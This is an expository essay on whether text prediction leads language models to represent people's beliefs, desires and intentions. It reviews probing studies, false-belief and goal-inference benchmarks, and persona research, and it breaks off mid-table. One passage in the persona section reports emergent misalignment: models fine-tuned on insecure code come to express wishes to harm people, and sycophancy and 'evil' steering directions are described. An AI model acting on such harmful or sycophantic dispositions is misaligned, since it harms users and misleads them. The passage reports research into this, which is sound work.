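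In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and, without knowing any English, learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, because those replies only have to fit the conversation. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can only send vague praise, because it doesn't know what coconuts or rope are. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give her any useful advice. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar request.

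The octopus story combines two abilities that a system could have separately: linking words to objects and inferring what a speaker wants. An octopus that has never left the sea can't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It might still work out that A wants practical help quickly, because messages with that purpose follow certain messages and lead to others. Prediction provides a limited form of the "means of hypothesizing and testing" intents that Bender and Koller say is necessary for recovering them, since a wrong guess about what A wants will make the octopus underestimate the probability of her next messages. The octopus could end up with an internal variable that serves as A's aim when it predicts the conversation, without any link to real bears. The argument from prediction requires only such a variable, even though having one doesn't count as grasping meaning as Bender and Koller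 define it.

They also argue that no amount of text would make up for the missing intents, because people keep forming new ones and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a good objection to memorising, but it doesn't count against a predictor that infers the intent and predicts from it. It is also one reason to expect such a predictor to do better than one that memorises.

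Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, but answer that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret these tests. That seems wrong for next-token prediction, because the expected output is a token in the file, and a model that can work it out has a lower loss. Ordinary writing contains something similar to unit tests when a writer describes what someone wanted, what she did and how it turned out.

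Current assistants give sensible advice about bears, which is evidence against the octopus story as a forecast of behaviour. But it doesn't show that text prediction alone is enough to produce such advice, because assistants have also had post-training and many have learned from images.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that models predicting text sometimes infer rough and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who wrote it, or of people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations drive the prediction, much as a person's state of mind drives what she writes.

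He pictures a corpus as the result of a chain. A writer with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance $U$. The model is trained only on the utterances, whose probabilities are

$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(B,D)\; p(I \mid B,D)\; p(U \mid I).$$

Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so to predict the rest, a model has to infer what else such an author would believe rather than rely on what most people think.

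To show that a network can learn this without labels, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements chosen at random from its author's beliefs. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, none labeled with its author's type.

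Type A could have written 31 per cent of the articles that the network then produced, type B could have written 33 per cent, and the remaining 36 per cent fitted only type O. So the network didn't just mix together the encyclopedia's contradictory statements. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy.

That is about as high as possible if each token is a statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author of type O will then choose all five statements from the same set one time in 16, and an ideal observer will mistake that author for type A or B. Since a third of the authors are type O, the observer is right in $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{16}$ of cases, or 97.9 per cent. Knowing the type also helps with prediction, because knowing that an author is type A halves the number of possible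 statements, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty about each.

Andreas next set the network's starting state to its average state on articles by type A. Of the samples the network then produced, 89 per cent were type A and the rest were type O. So this state affects what the network writes.

It is less clear whether the network represents an author. It could do equally well by recording whether the article so far contains a statement that only A believes and whether it contains one that only B believes. These two facts about the text determine the author's likely type, just as a count of past steps determined the likely goal of the agent in the corridor. The toy authors also have no aims, as Andreas acknowledges. They list their beliefs without a purpose or an intended reader.

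### Reviews, beakers and truthful answers

For evidence from real language, Andreas used experiments already published by 2022. One of these, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) by Alec Radford and colleagues, describes a network trained on a dataset of over 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracks the reviewer's attitude. The training text did not include the star ratings, yet Andreas reports that the unit's value predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy.

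Writers who express the same attitude can have different aims. A satisfied customer and a paid reviewer both write favourably, so the unit should have a similar value for both, although the customer is trying to help readers and the paid reviewer is trying to mislead them. Attitude is also unusually easy to learn, because it affects word choice throughout a review.

His evidence that language models represent beliefs comes from a study of two models, BART and T5, that read text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. Linear probes recovered the states of the described objects with up to 97 per cent accuracy. After the experimenters edited a beaker's representation to mark it as empty, the models never generated an instruction to pour anything out of it. The study is good evidence that the models represent the situation. Calling this a representation of someone's beliefs adds an assumption,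 because in these texts the writer's beliefs about the beaker match its actual state. Distinguishing the two would require a text in which somebody is mistaken.

The evidence offered for desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Stephanie Lin and colleagues designed so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. The figure rose to 58 per cent with a prompt attributing the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, and fell below 20 per cent with a prompt containing conspiracy theories.

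Lin's models therefore had some correct information that they did not give by default. But the helpful prompt stated the professor's aim, so the models did not have to infer it. A model could also improve by learning that text about professors tends to contain textbook answers, without representing a desire to tell the truth. The experiment measured only answers, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

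A better test of whether models infer aims would vary only the purpose of a text and keep its attitude, topic and style the same. Researchers could collect honest and paid reviews that all praise the product, train a probe to tell the two kinds apart on reviews of kettles, and test it on reviews of hotels. They could then edit the model's supposed representation of the aim and check whether the rest of the review it writes changes to match, for example by no longer mentioning small faults.

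Andreas claims little more than this evidence supports, saying that the experiments show "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions. He also gives an example of a GPT-3 model failing to keep its narrator consistent. She says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls her mother always making it for her. He warns that models trained without labels often learn the wrong hidden variables, and that a network with a fixed number of layers can't in general carry out the open-ended search that planning may need. He suggests labelling a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals, because a few labels have greatly helped with the similar problem of learning grammar.

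### What cooperative speakers reveal

Another approach is to assume that writers have a particular goal and work out what information that goal leaves in the text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) did this for entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, so "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

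They begin with a very simple speaker, who picks at random from the sentences she believes. For this speaker, they prove that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx),$$

where $p(xy)$ is the probability that she says $x$ and then $y$.

Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two cats, and the only sentences are "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". A speaker has a choice only if John has two cats, when the last two sentences are both true. The probability that she says "two cats" twice is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{12}$, and the probability of "two cats" followed by "a cat" is also $\tfrac{1}{12}$, so the equality holds, as it should. It fails in the other direction, because "a cat" followed by "two cats" has probability $\tfrac{1}{12}$, while "a cat" twice has probability $\tfrac{5}{12}$. We can therefore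 tell from the probabilities alone that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", and not the reverse.

People don't choose true sentences at random, so the main result concerns speakers who try to be informative without wasting words. Merrill and colleagues call them Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. Such a speaker, with beliefs $w$ and having said $x$, says $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big).$$

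Here $I$ is the information that $y$ gives a listener who has already heard $x$, $c$ is the cost of saying $y$ (its length, for example), and $\alpha$ sets how much the information matters. For these speakers, the 2022 paper derives the condition that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})},$$

where "end" means that the text stops. The left side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping there, and the right side compares repeating $y$ with stopping. If $x$ entails $y$, adding $y$ is as pointless as saying $y$ twice. (A later erratum allows for some false positives, when $y$ almost contradicts $x$.)

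This directly challenges the claim that text contains no usable trace of what speakers mean to achieve. The corpus has no labels or images, but an ideal predictor's probabilities would still contain the entailments between sentences because the speakers were trying to inform someone. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that entailment relates sentences to each other, whereas they define meaning as a link to something outside language.

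A real corpus is a much poorer source of information about entailment than an ideal predictor. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would require about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about $10^{17}$. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on $p(yy)$, the probability of a sentence $y$ appearing twice in a row. People rarely repeat sentences this way, so errors in that probability hardly affect the loss, and training does little to correct them.

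Merrill and colleagues tried the test on an artificial language with three possible situations and seven utterances, and it worked fairly well. They trained simple models on up to 10 million texts by simulated Gricean speakers. Pairs with an entailment scored much closer to the predicted value than other pairs. A model that predicted each utterance from the previous two did better than one that only counted whole texts. They still doubted that neural language models trained on human text would pass.

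### The right signal in the wrong direction

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried it. They took pairs of English sentences that people had labelled for entailment and used models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama, to compute

$$S = \log \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} - \log \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}.$$

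According to the theory, $S$ should be near zero when $x$ entails $y$ and higher when it doesn't. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the entailed pairs instead tended to score higher. The score separated the two groups better than chance, though far from perfectly, and the direction stayed reversed when the researchers left out contradictions. Only some narrower sets, such as those built around "and" and "or", matched the theory.

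Models that predicted ordinary text better also separated the pairs better on the broad collections. In one 12-billion-parameter model, the separation improved sharply after about 1 billion tokens of training. So the signal seems to come from learning to predict text, though its direction was surprising.

Merrill and colleagues suspected that real writers are more repetitive than Gricean ones. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and used two classifiers and a manual check to find runs where the last sentence followed from the other five. This happened in 0.24 to 1.88 per cent of the runs, depending on the source. By their rough estimate, a Gricean speaker would write such a sentence at most about once in 20,000 sentences, and probably less often. People repeat things for emphasis, like the reviewer who complains about a lemon in his beer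 and adds that it was not an orange. They also sum up what they have described or draw a conclusion from it.

The reversed results probably don't come from speakers repeating themselves in case the listener missed something, because a version of the test that cancels out this kind of repetition still produced them. A good explanation may also make its conclusion easier to take in, which would make people more likely to state conclusions that already follow. Merrill and colleagues consider this explanation more promising but haven't shown that it predicts where the reversal occurs. Errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

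The theory assumed that every writer had the same aim and pursued it in a simple way, but people didn't write as it predicted. Models trained on human text learned some of the regularities that the theory had missed. That success doesn't show that the models represent anyone's aim. A model could learn that reviews end with a verdict, for example, without representing the verdict's purpose.

### Characters learned in pretraining

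Some newer work looks for representations of writers and characters inside the network. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on Andreas's idea that predicting text teaches a model to simulate the people who produce it. They argue that a base model learns characters, or personas, from real people, fiction and other AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They published the work on Anthropic's alignment blog, and much of their evidence comes from the company's own Claude models.

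The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues say that writing this requires modelling both characters' beliefs, intentions and desires. A single story is weak evidence of such modelling, because envious colleagues are common in fiction and the model may have learned the plot.

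Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters, with helpful professionals close to the Assistant's end. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent people who resemble an assistant. Learning to predict text had therefore produced a representation of this type of person before anyone trained the model to act like one.

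Other results come from models that have had post-training, but suggest a link to pretraining. Chen and colleagues found directions in models' activations for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and shifting the activations along these directions produces the corresponding behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after further training on a narrow task. The feature that most strongly controlled this behaviour was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents.

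Like a chess player's skill, these traits describe what someone is generally like. They reveal little about what that person wants on a particular occasion, since a sarcastic writer can be trying to amuse, wound or persuade.

Experiments on further training bear more directly on whether models infer an author's intentions. Training a model to give insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. If the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly harmful. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what the code implies about its author. Someone who adds a vulnerability to a program unasked is probably careless or malicious, while someone who adds one on request is following instructions. In a similar case, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States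 has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

This result is better evidence than sentiment, because the code is the same in both conditions and only the apparent intention differs. But there is a simpler explanation. When every training request asks for insecure code, the model may learn to produce it only after such a request, so the change wouldn't spread to other conversations. The wording of the request could therefore limit the effect even if the network never represented an intention. The models had also been post-trained before the experiment began.

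Comparing a post-trained model with its base model helps to separate how the model represents other people's preferences from the preferences that post-training gives it. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it avoids, then had the model continue the user's message. In one example, Claude predicted the outcome leading to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. Over 50 versions of the message, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The bias therefore came from post-training, but someone studying Claude alone could have mistaken it for something the model learned by predicting text.

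Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how completely personas explain an assistant's behaviour. Some of the representations in a post-trained model are new, and the ones inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret. If so, current methods find too many familiar human traits and miss whatever is less familiar.

### Must a predictor of people think like them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that predicting what a person writes is a different and harder task than roughly reproducing what she does in her head. Somebody who writes "3127 = 53 × 59" can pick the two primes and multiply them. A predictor comes to 3127 first and has to find the factors. With large enough primes, that is practically impossible, even though the writer can still multiply them easily.

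Yudkowsky argues that much of what people write is harder to predict than to write. A paper may report the results of an experiment, and a song may take an hour to write, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. People also make errors without trying, but predicting a particular error requires knowing that person well. He compares the predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He concludes that the task can demand more than human ability, and that it would be surprising if networks trained on it came to think as people do.

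One published reply accepts that the prediction task has no ceiling but rejects the inference about how networks think. Human brains also predict, and predicting everything the eye receives would be just as hard as predicting all text. What a system learns depends on its data, design and limited resources, so little can be inferred about it from how hard perfect prediction would be. A limited predictor wouldn't waste capacity on random slips it can't foresee. The most efficient way to predict systematic errors may well be to copy the process that causes them, which would make the network more like the writer.

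Another reply illustrates the point about perfect scores with a version of rock, paper, scissors where each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A player who wins a third of the time hasn't begun to break it, and the difficulty of perfect play is not evidence of that player's ability.

Yudkowsky has explained that he was answering people who think a system trained on human text can't become smarter than the writers. His critics largely agree with him on that narrower point, and the chess networks that outplayed everyone in their training data are a small example. The actress analogy also has some support from Maia-2, which can represent threats that it predicts beginners will miss, and from the effect of the careful professor on Lin's models.

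Neither example shows how a network predicts the error. It could have a model of the beginner's limited view, or only a record of which threats beginners tend to miss. A further reply suggests testing how much a model depends on human thinking by having it predict the outcome of a news story directly, then having it predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the step-by-step method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing the steps that people take. If direct prediction does better, the model has picked up something about events that people don't put into words.

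## Keeping track of what characters believe and want

Unlike the texts about beakers, the false-belief test includes a character who is mistaken. For example, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is out, Mary moves the book to a basket. John comes back and looks for the book in the ...

Most readers expect "box", although the book is in the basket. A predictor that tracked only the facts would expect "basket". In the control version, John watches Mary move the book, so "basket" fits both the facts and his belief. The two versions share nearly all their words, and a model passes only if its prediction changes with what John saw. Giving "box" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1 in the first version lowers the model's loss on that word by about 3.2 bits.

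### Scores on false-belief stories

In 2023 Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, might have emerged spontaneously in large language models, because they had begun to pass tests like this one. Tomer Ullman replied that they failed when the tests were trivially altered. In one altered test, the container was transparent, so the character could see what was inside, but the model still gave the answer that fits the usual story. It may have learned the usual pattern of such stories without tracking what the characters could see.

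In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 41 models from five families. They chose models with public weights, partly because outsiders can't check whether a closed model was trained on the test. The 192 passages came from 12 scenarios like the one about John. Half ended by explicitly mentioning a belief ("John thinks the book is in the") and half ended with an action ("John looks for the book in the"). The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations.

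In 14 of the 41 models, what the character had seen reliably shifted these probabilities, always in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average was 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People completing the same passages were right 82.7 per cent of the time. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage points.

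Commercial assistants have done better on some simple stories. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 86.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Pro on BigToM, a collection of short stories about what a character believes or will do. On Hi-ToM, which covers beliefs about other people's beliefs, they scored 50.0 and 57.5 per cent. Both models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how the best current assistants would do.

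Models can also score well by learning patterns in the tests. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) finds that plain fine-tuning on examples is enough for models to score competitively, including on other tests of the same type. It concludes that models may be able to solve these tests without simulating anyone's mental states step by step.

### What prediction alone contributes

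Most of the 41 models came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, which helps to separate the effects of prediction from those of post-training. The base version of OLMo 2 13B and its tuned versions were among the best performers. Trott and colleagues found that, after controlling for model size and the amount of training text, instruction tuning made no significant difference to accuracy across the whole sample. Prediction alone can therefore teach a model to pass many of these tests.

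In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) looked at when this happens by giving the same passages to checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training. The Pythia models, which trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its larger training corpus. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in the main phase of pretraining.

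What they had learned was fragile. At the end of that phase, both models did better than chance on false-belief passages with "thinks" but systematically worse than chance on those with "looks for". The larger model also had a sudden late drop in accuracy on "thinks" passages where the character had watched the move.

A crude rule that picks the old location after "thinks" and the new one after "looks for", regardless of what the character saw, would produce a similar pattern. This rule would get exactly half the passages right, so it can't fully explain a score of 74.5 per cent, but the model seems to rely on something like it. The rule is a reasonable way to predict text, because a writer who says that John "thinks" the book is in the box often means that he is wrong. If he were right, the writer could say "knows".

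Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" made people, like language models, more likely to choose the old location, and the size of the effect was within the range they found in the models. But what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models. The statistics of language might therefore explain people's response to "thinks", but they don't yet explain how well people keep track of what someone knows.

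Post-training did help in one important case. Rivière and colleagues found that it markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on false-belief passages with "looks for", where the verb doesn't hint at the answer. Accuracy on passages with "thinks" hardly changed. They mention concurrent work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, which also found that post-training improved performance on false beliefs, but only slightly, and had mixed effects on true beliefs.

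Rivière and colleagues also asked simpler questions about the same stories, such as where the object was at the end or who had moved it. Models generally learned to answer these earlier and more accurately than the false-belief questions, as we would expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts. But the 13-billion-parameter model confused one character's knowledge with another's. When a story's last sentence was about the character who had moved the object, and so knew where it was, the model still gave more weight to the old location if the other character had missed the move.

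### Reading a belief from the activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 7 billion parameters, represents a character's belief separately from the facts. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each version of this story with a statement about what the pitcher contained, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token.

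They trained two linear probes on each head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether it matched Noor's belief. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right over 80 per cent of the time on stories they hadn't been trained on.

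These few heads are more informative than they may look. Let $o$ be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let $v$ be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't. Whether the statement matches her belief is then

$$b = o \times v.$$

A linear probe can't compute this product, just as it couldn't compute the colour of an Othello disc from "mine" and the player to move. If a head only stored $o$ and $v$ along separate directions, the probe would perform at chance. The heads where the probe succeeds must therefore contain something closer to the product itself.

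That combination might still not amount to a belief. The stories all follow a template in which the character knows one state of affairs and an event then changes it. A network could match the statement against the first state whenever "does not see" appears. That rule would be useful for these stories but would fail if, say, Noor tasted the milk.

Zhu and colleagues next shifted the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions. The most effective direction came from a probe for both labels at once and represented "true for the character but false in fact". The table shows the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes. The last column counts a scenario as correct only if the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

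| Model and edit | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no edit | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat, no edit | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat, belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last column matters most, because an edit that only made the model answer more often that characters are mistaken would raise the false-belief score and lower the other score. This seems to have happened in DeepSeek. In Mistral, the share of scenarios with two correct answers nearly doubled, so the edit did help it tell the two versions apart. This is good evidence that Mistral can use this information, although without the edit it mostly answered from the facts.

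The same directions had a weaker effect on two other tasks. When Mistral had to predict what the character would do, the share of stories where it got both versions right rose from 26 to 33 per cent. When it had to infer the character's belief from an action, the share rose from 16 to 22 per cent. DeepSeek improved from 31 to 37 per cent at predicting actions but not at inferring beliefs. All three tasks use the same kind of story, so this is fairly limited transfer.

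Other work suggests that the probe results aren't limited to one model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, found attention heads with information about characters' beliefs in two models that take video as well as text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes probing work in which belief representations improved with model size and instruction tuning, but shifted with the wording of the prompt. If instruction tuning improves the representations, we can't tell from Zhu and colleagues' results, which come from two tuned models, how much of the representations was already present after pretraining.

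### Matching each belief to its owner

A model also has to keep track of which character holds which belief. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes an algorithm for this and compares it with what happens inside a transformer. Suppose that in a story Ana fills a jug with milk and Ben fills a mug with tea, and neither knows what the other is doing. The model then has to work out what Ben believes is in the mug.

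1. The network labels each character, object and content by order of appearance. Ben is the second character, the mug is the second object, and tea is the second content.
2. It stores the labels for Ben and the mug together with the label for tea, which ties the three together.
3. When the question mentions Ben and the mug, the network makes fresh copies of their labels. Attention uses these to look back for the place that holds the same pair, and retrieves the label "second content".
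4. The network then uses that label to look back once more, this time for the word itself, and answers "tea".

The labels don't depend on the names, so the same procedure works for any two people and any two drinks, which makes it more general than a collection of remembered stories. But when the characters are unaware of each other, a record of who did what is enough to answer the question. John's case is harder because the network has to add Mary's move to its record of the facts while keeping it out of John's beliefs. The OLMo 2 model's confusion between the two characters is what we would expect if it sometimes retrieved the wrong person's record.

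### What is she looking for?

False-belief tests usually state or imply what the character wants. For example, John wants his book, and the model only has to work out where he thinks it is. There is much less evidence on whether language models can infer what a character wants.

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 600 questions based on 134 videos of simulated people searching for things in an apartment. Each question comes with a written description of the scene and the person's actions, and two possible answers, one clearly more likely. Half the questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. In one, Mary walks to a kitchen cabinet that contains a bag of chips, opens it and closes it again. The question is whether she has been trying to get the chips or a condiment bottle. She left the chips where they were, so the condiment bottle is the better answer.

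The table gives the percentage of correct answers when people and models had only the text. The last column covers questions like the one about Mary.

| | True beliefs | False beliefs | All goals | Goal after closing a container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4 | 97.0 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0 | 11.0 | 33.0 | 21.3 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 50.7 |
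| Inverse planning with GPT-J | 88.0 | 69.0 | 61.7 | 30.7 |
| Inverse planning with LLaMA 2 | 89.0 | 68.0 | 58.7 | 50.7 |

GPT-4's score of 2.7 per cent is far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so its errors were systematic. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 answered as if the goal had to be something inside the container. This is a sensible heuristic for most text, because a person who goes to a cabinet and opens it usually wants something in it. It fails here because it leaves out what Mary did after she looked inside.

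The questions aren't easy, since people given only the text got about a quarter of the goal questions wrong. When they also had the video, their score on those questions rose to 88.5 per cent, whereas GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 34.7. The results on the false-belief questions show a similar failure. In these questions, a person is about to open a container that doesn't hold what she wants, so she presumably thinks it does, but GPT-4 mostly answered according to what was really there.

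### Adding an explicit planner

The last two rows of the table come from a method that Jin and colleagues built on inverse planning, the approach that explained people's judgements about aliens in mazes. GPT-4 first turns the description into a list of facts and actions. A program then works out what the person could have seen and where she might still expect to find each object. Finally, a small language model estimates how likely each of her actions would be under each possible goal and belief. The method uses these estimates in Bayes' rule to choose the better explanation.

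The method scored 58.7 or 61.7 per cent on questions about goals, depending on which small model it used, compared with 34.0 per cent for GPT-4 alone. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, scored near chance when answering the questions directly, but it was far more useful in this method, where it only had to predict actions from a given goal and belief.

Jin and colleagues had also fine-tuned the small models on simulated household behaviour, which accounts for some of the gain. But they report that their method beat GPT-4 on its own even when the small models hadn't been fine-tuned this way. This suggests that predicting text had taught the small models something about how goals lead to actions, even though they couldn't use it to work backwards from actions to goals. The program's record of what the person had seen must also have helped. The method still did poorly on the questions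 about closed containers.

The method needs a person to specify in advance which mental states matter. *AutoToM* leaves this to a language model as well. For each question, the model proposes a few mental variables, suggests possible values for them and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The method scores the resulting explanation $M$ of a question $q$ by

$$U(M,q) = -H - \alpha |M|,$$

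where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each one. If the score is too low, it adds a variable or takes in an earlier step of the story.

In one example, Kavya, a florist, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and she starts arranging a bouquet with the same roses. The question is whether she believes they are still fresh. An explanation using only the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes leaves the odds even, because the story doesn't say whether she noticed the damage. The uncertainty is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and with a penalty of 0.04 the score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. The method therefore adds her goal and her action. Someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, which suggests that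 Kavya believes they are fresh.

The method scored 75.5 per cent on MMToM-QA, counting belief and goal questions together, when GPT-4o supplied all the estimates. GPT-4o alone scored 44.0 per cent. The gain on BigToM was much smaller, from 82.4 to 86.9 per cent, probably because its stories are short and GPT-4o already did well on them. GPT-4o evidently had much of the knowledge needed for the harder questions but failed to combine it when it answered directly. That knowledge may have come from pretraining or from later training, and this comparison can't distinguish between them.

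### Desires in a negotiation

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, searched the activations of two models for information about what people in a conversation believe, desire and intend. In their main test, two people negotiate over food, water and firewood, and each cares about some of these more than others. The researchers ran a model on the conversation, took its activations at one layer, and inserted them into a second copy of the model. The second copy had to answer questions about the speakers without reading the conversation.

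At the best layers, the second copy identified a speaker's desires about 41 per cent of the time, beliefs 28 per cent and intentions 21 per cent. Accuracy fell sharply in later layers. For one speaker's desires in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 37 per cent at layer 0, 41 per cent at layer 2 and 2 per cent at layer 24. Li, Shi and Deng conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers.

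That conclusion is doubtful. The second copy is a complete language model, so, like any powerful probe, it can do much of the reasoning itself. At layer 0 the activations probably contain little more than the words of the conversation, and the second copy may simply have read those words. The low scores in later layers might only mean that the second copy can't read activations in the form they take there.

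The researchers also suggest that intentions are harder to represent than beliefs or desires, but their results on a second set of conversations, in which one person tries to persuade another, don't fit this. The second copy identified the listener's intention from Llama's early layers about 88 per cent of the time, and the listener's belief less than 60 per cent of the time. Which mental state looks hardest to represent evidently depends on the conversations and the questions.

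Li, Shi and Deng then trained the first copy's early layers so that the second copy would answer questions about the speakers correctly. After this training, human judges' ratings of the model's use of the other person's mental state in negotiations rose from 0.165 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement shows that better information about desires can lead to better replies. But because the training used labelled beliefs, desires and intentions, the result doesn't show what the model had learned from text.

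In their example, a model correctly answers that its negotiating partner wants firewood, but offers water when simply told to continue the negotiation. It makes a suitable offer when asked to consider the partner's mental state first. *BASIS* (2026), which tests whether models take account of a user's mistaken beliefs when solving a problem, likewise finds that solutions generally improve when the model is told to infer those beliefs first. In both cases, the model can infer a mental state but fail to use it, much as with the hidden grid of fruit names.

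Both models in *CoSToM* had been through post-training before the experiment, as had GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For beliefs, the OLMo 2 checkpoints show at least roughly what came from prediction and what came later, but none of these studies shows this for goals. The closest evidence comes from GPT-J, which was no better than chance at naming a person's goal but could help a program find it. GPT-J is small and old, and the false-belief results suggest that size and the amount of training text matter a lot, so a larger base model might do better. Questions like the one about Mary and the cabinet would be a good test of such a model, because the familiar heuristic gives the wrong answer.

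## Predicting the choices people actually make

The writer of a story about Mary and the cabinet decides what Mary wants, but nobody scripts the choices of real people, who often choose badly by their own standards. If predicting text teaches a model how people behave, the model should be able to forecast these choices, including the mistakes. Its forecasts can be tested against the millions of choices that psychologists have recorded.

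### Forecasting gambles

Many of these records are of gambles, because expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability, gives a simple standard for a rational choice. An 80 per cent chance of winning 4 points has an expected value of 3.2 points, but many people prefer a certain 3.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset. Each problem is a choice between two gambles, and at least 15 people had answered it. The models were given a description of the gambles and asked which one a person would choose, either answering directly or reasoning step by step first. The table shows how strongly their forecasts correlated with people's choices and with the option that has the higher expected value.

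| Forecaster | People's choices, direct | People's choices, after reasoning | Expected value, direct | Expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
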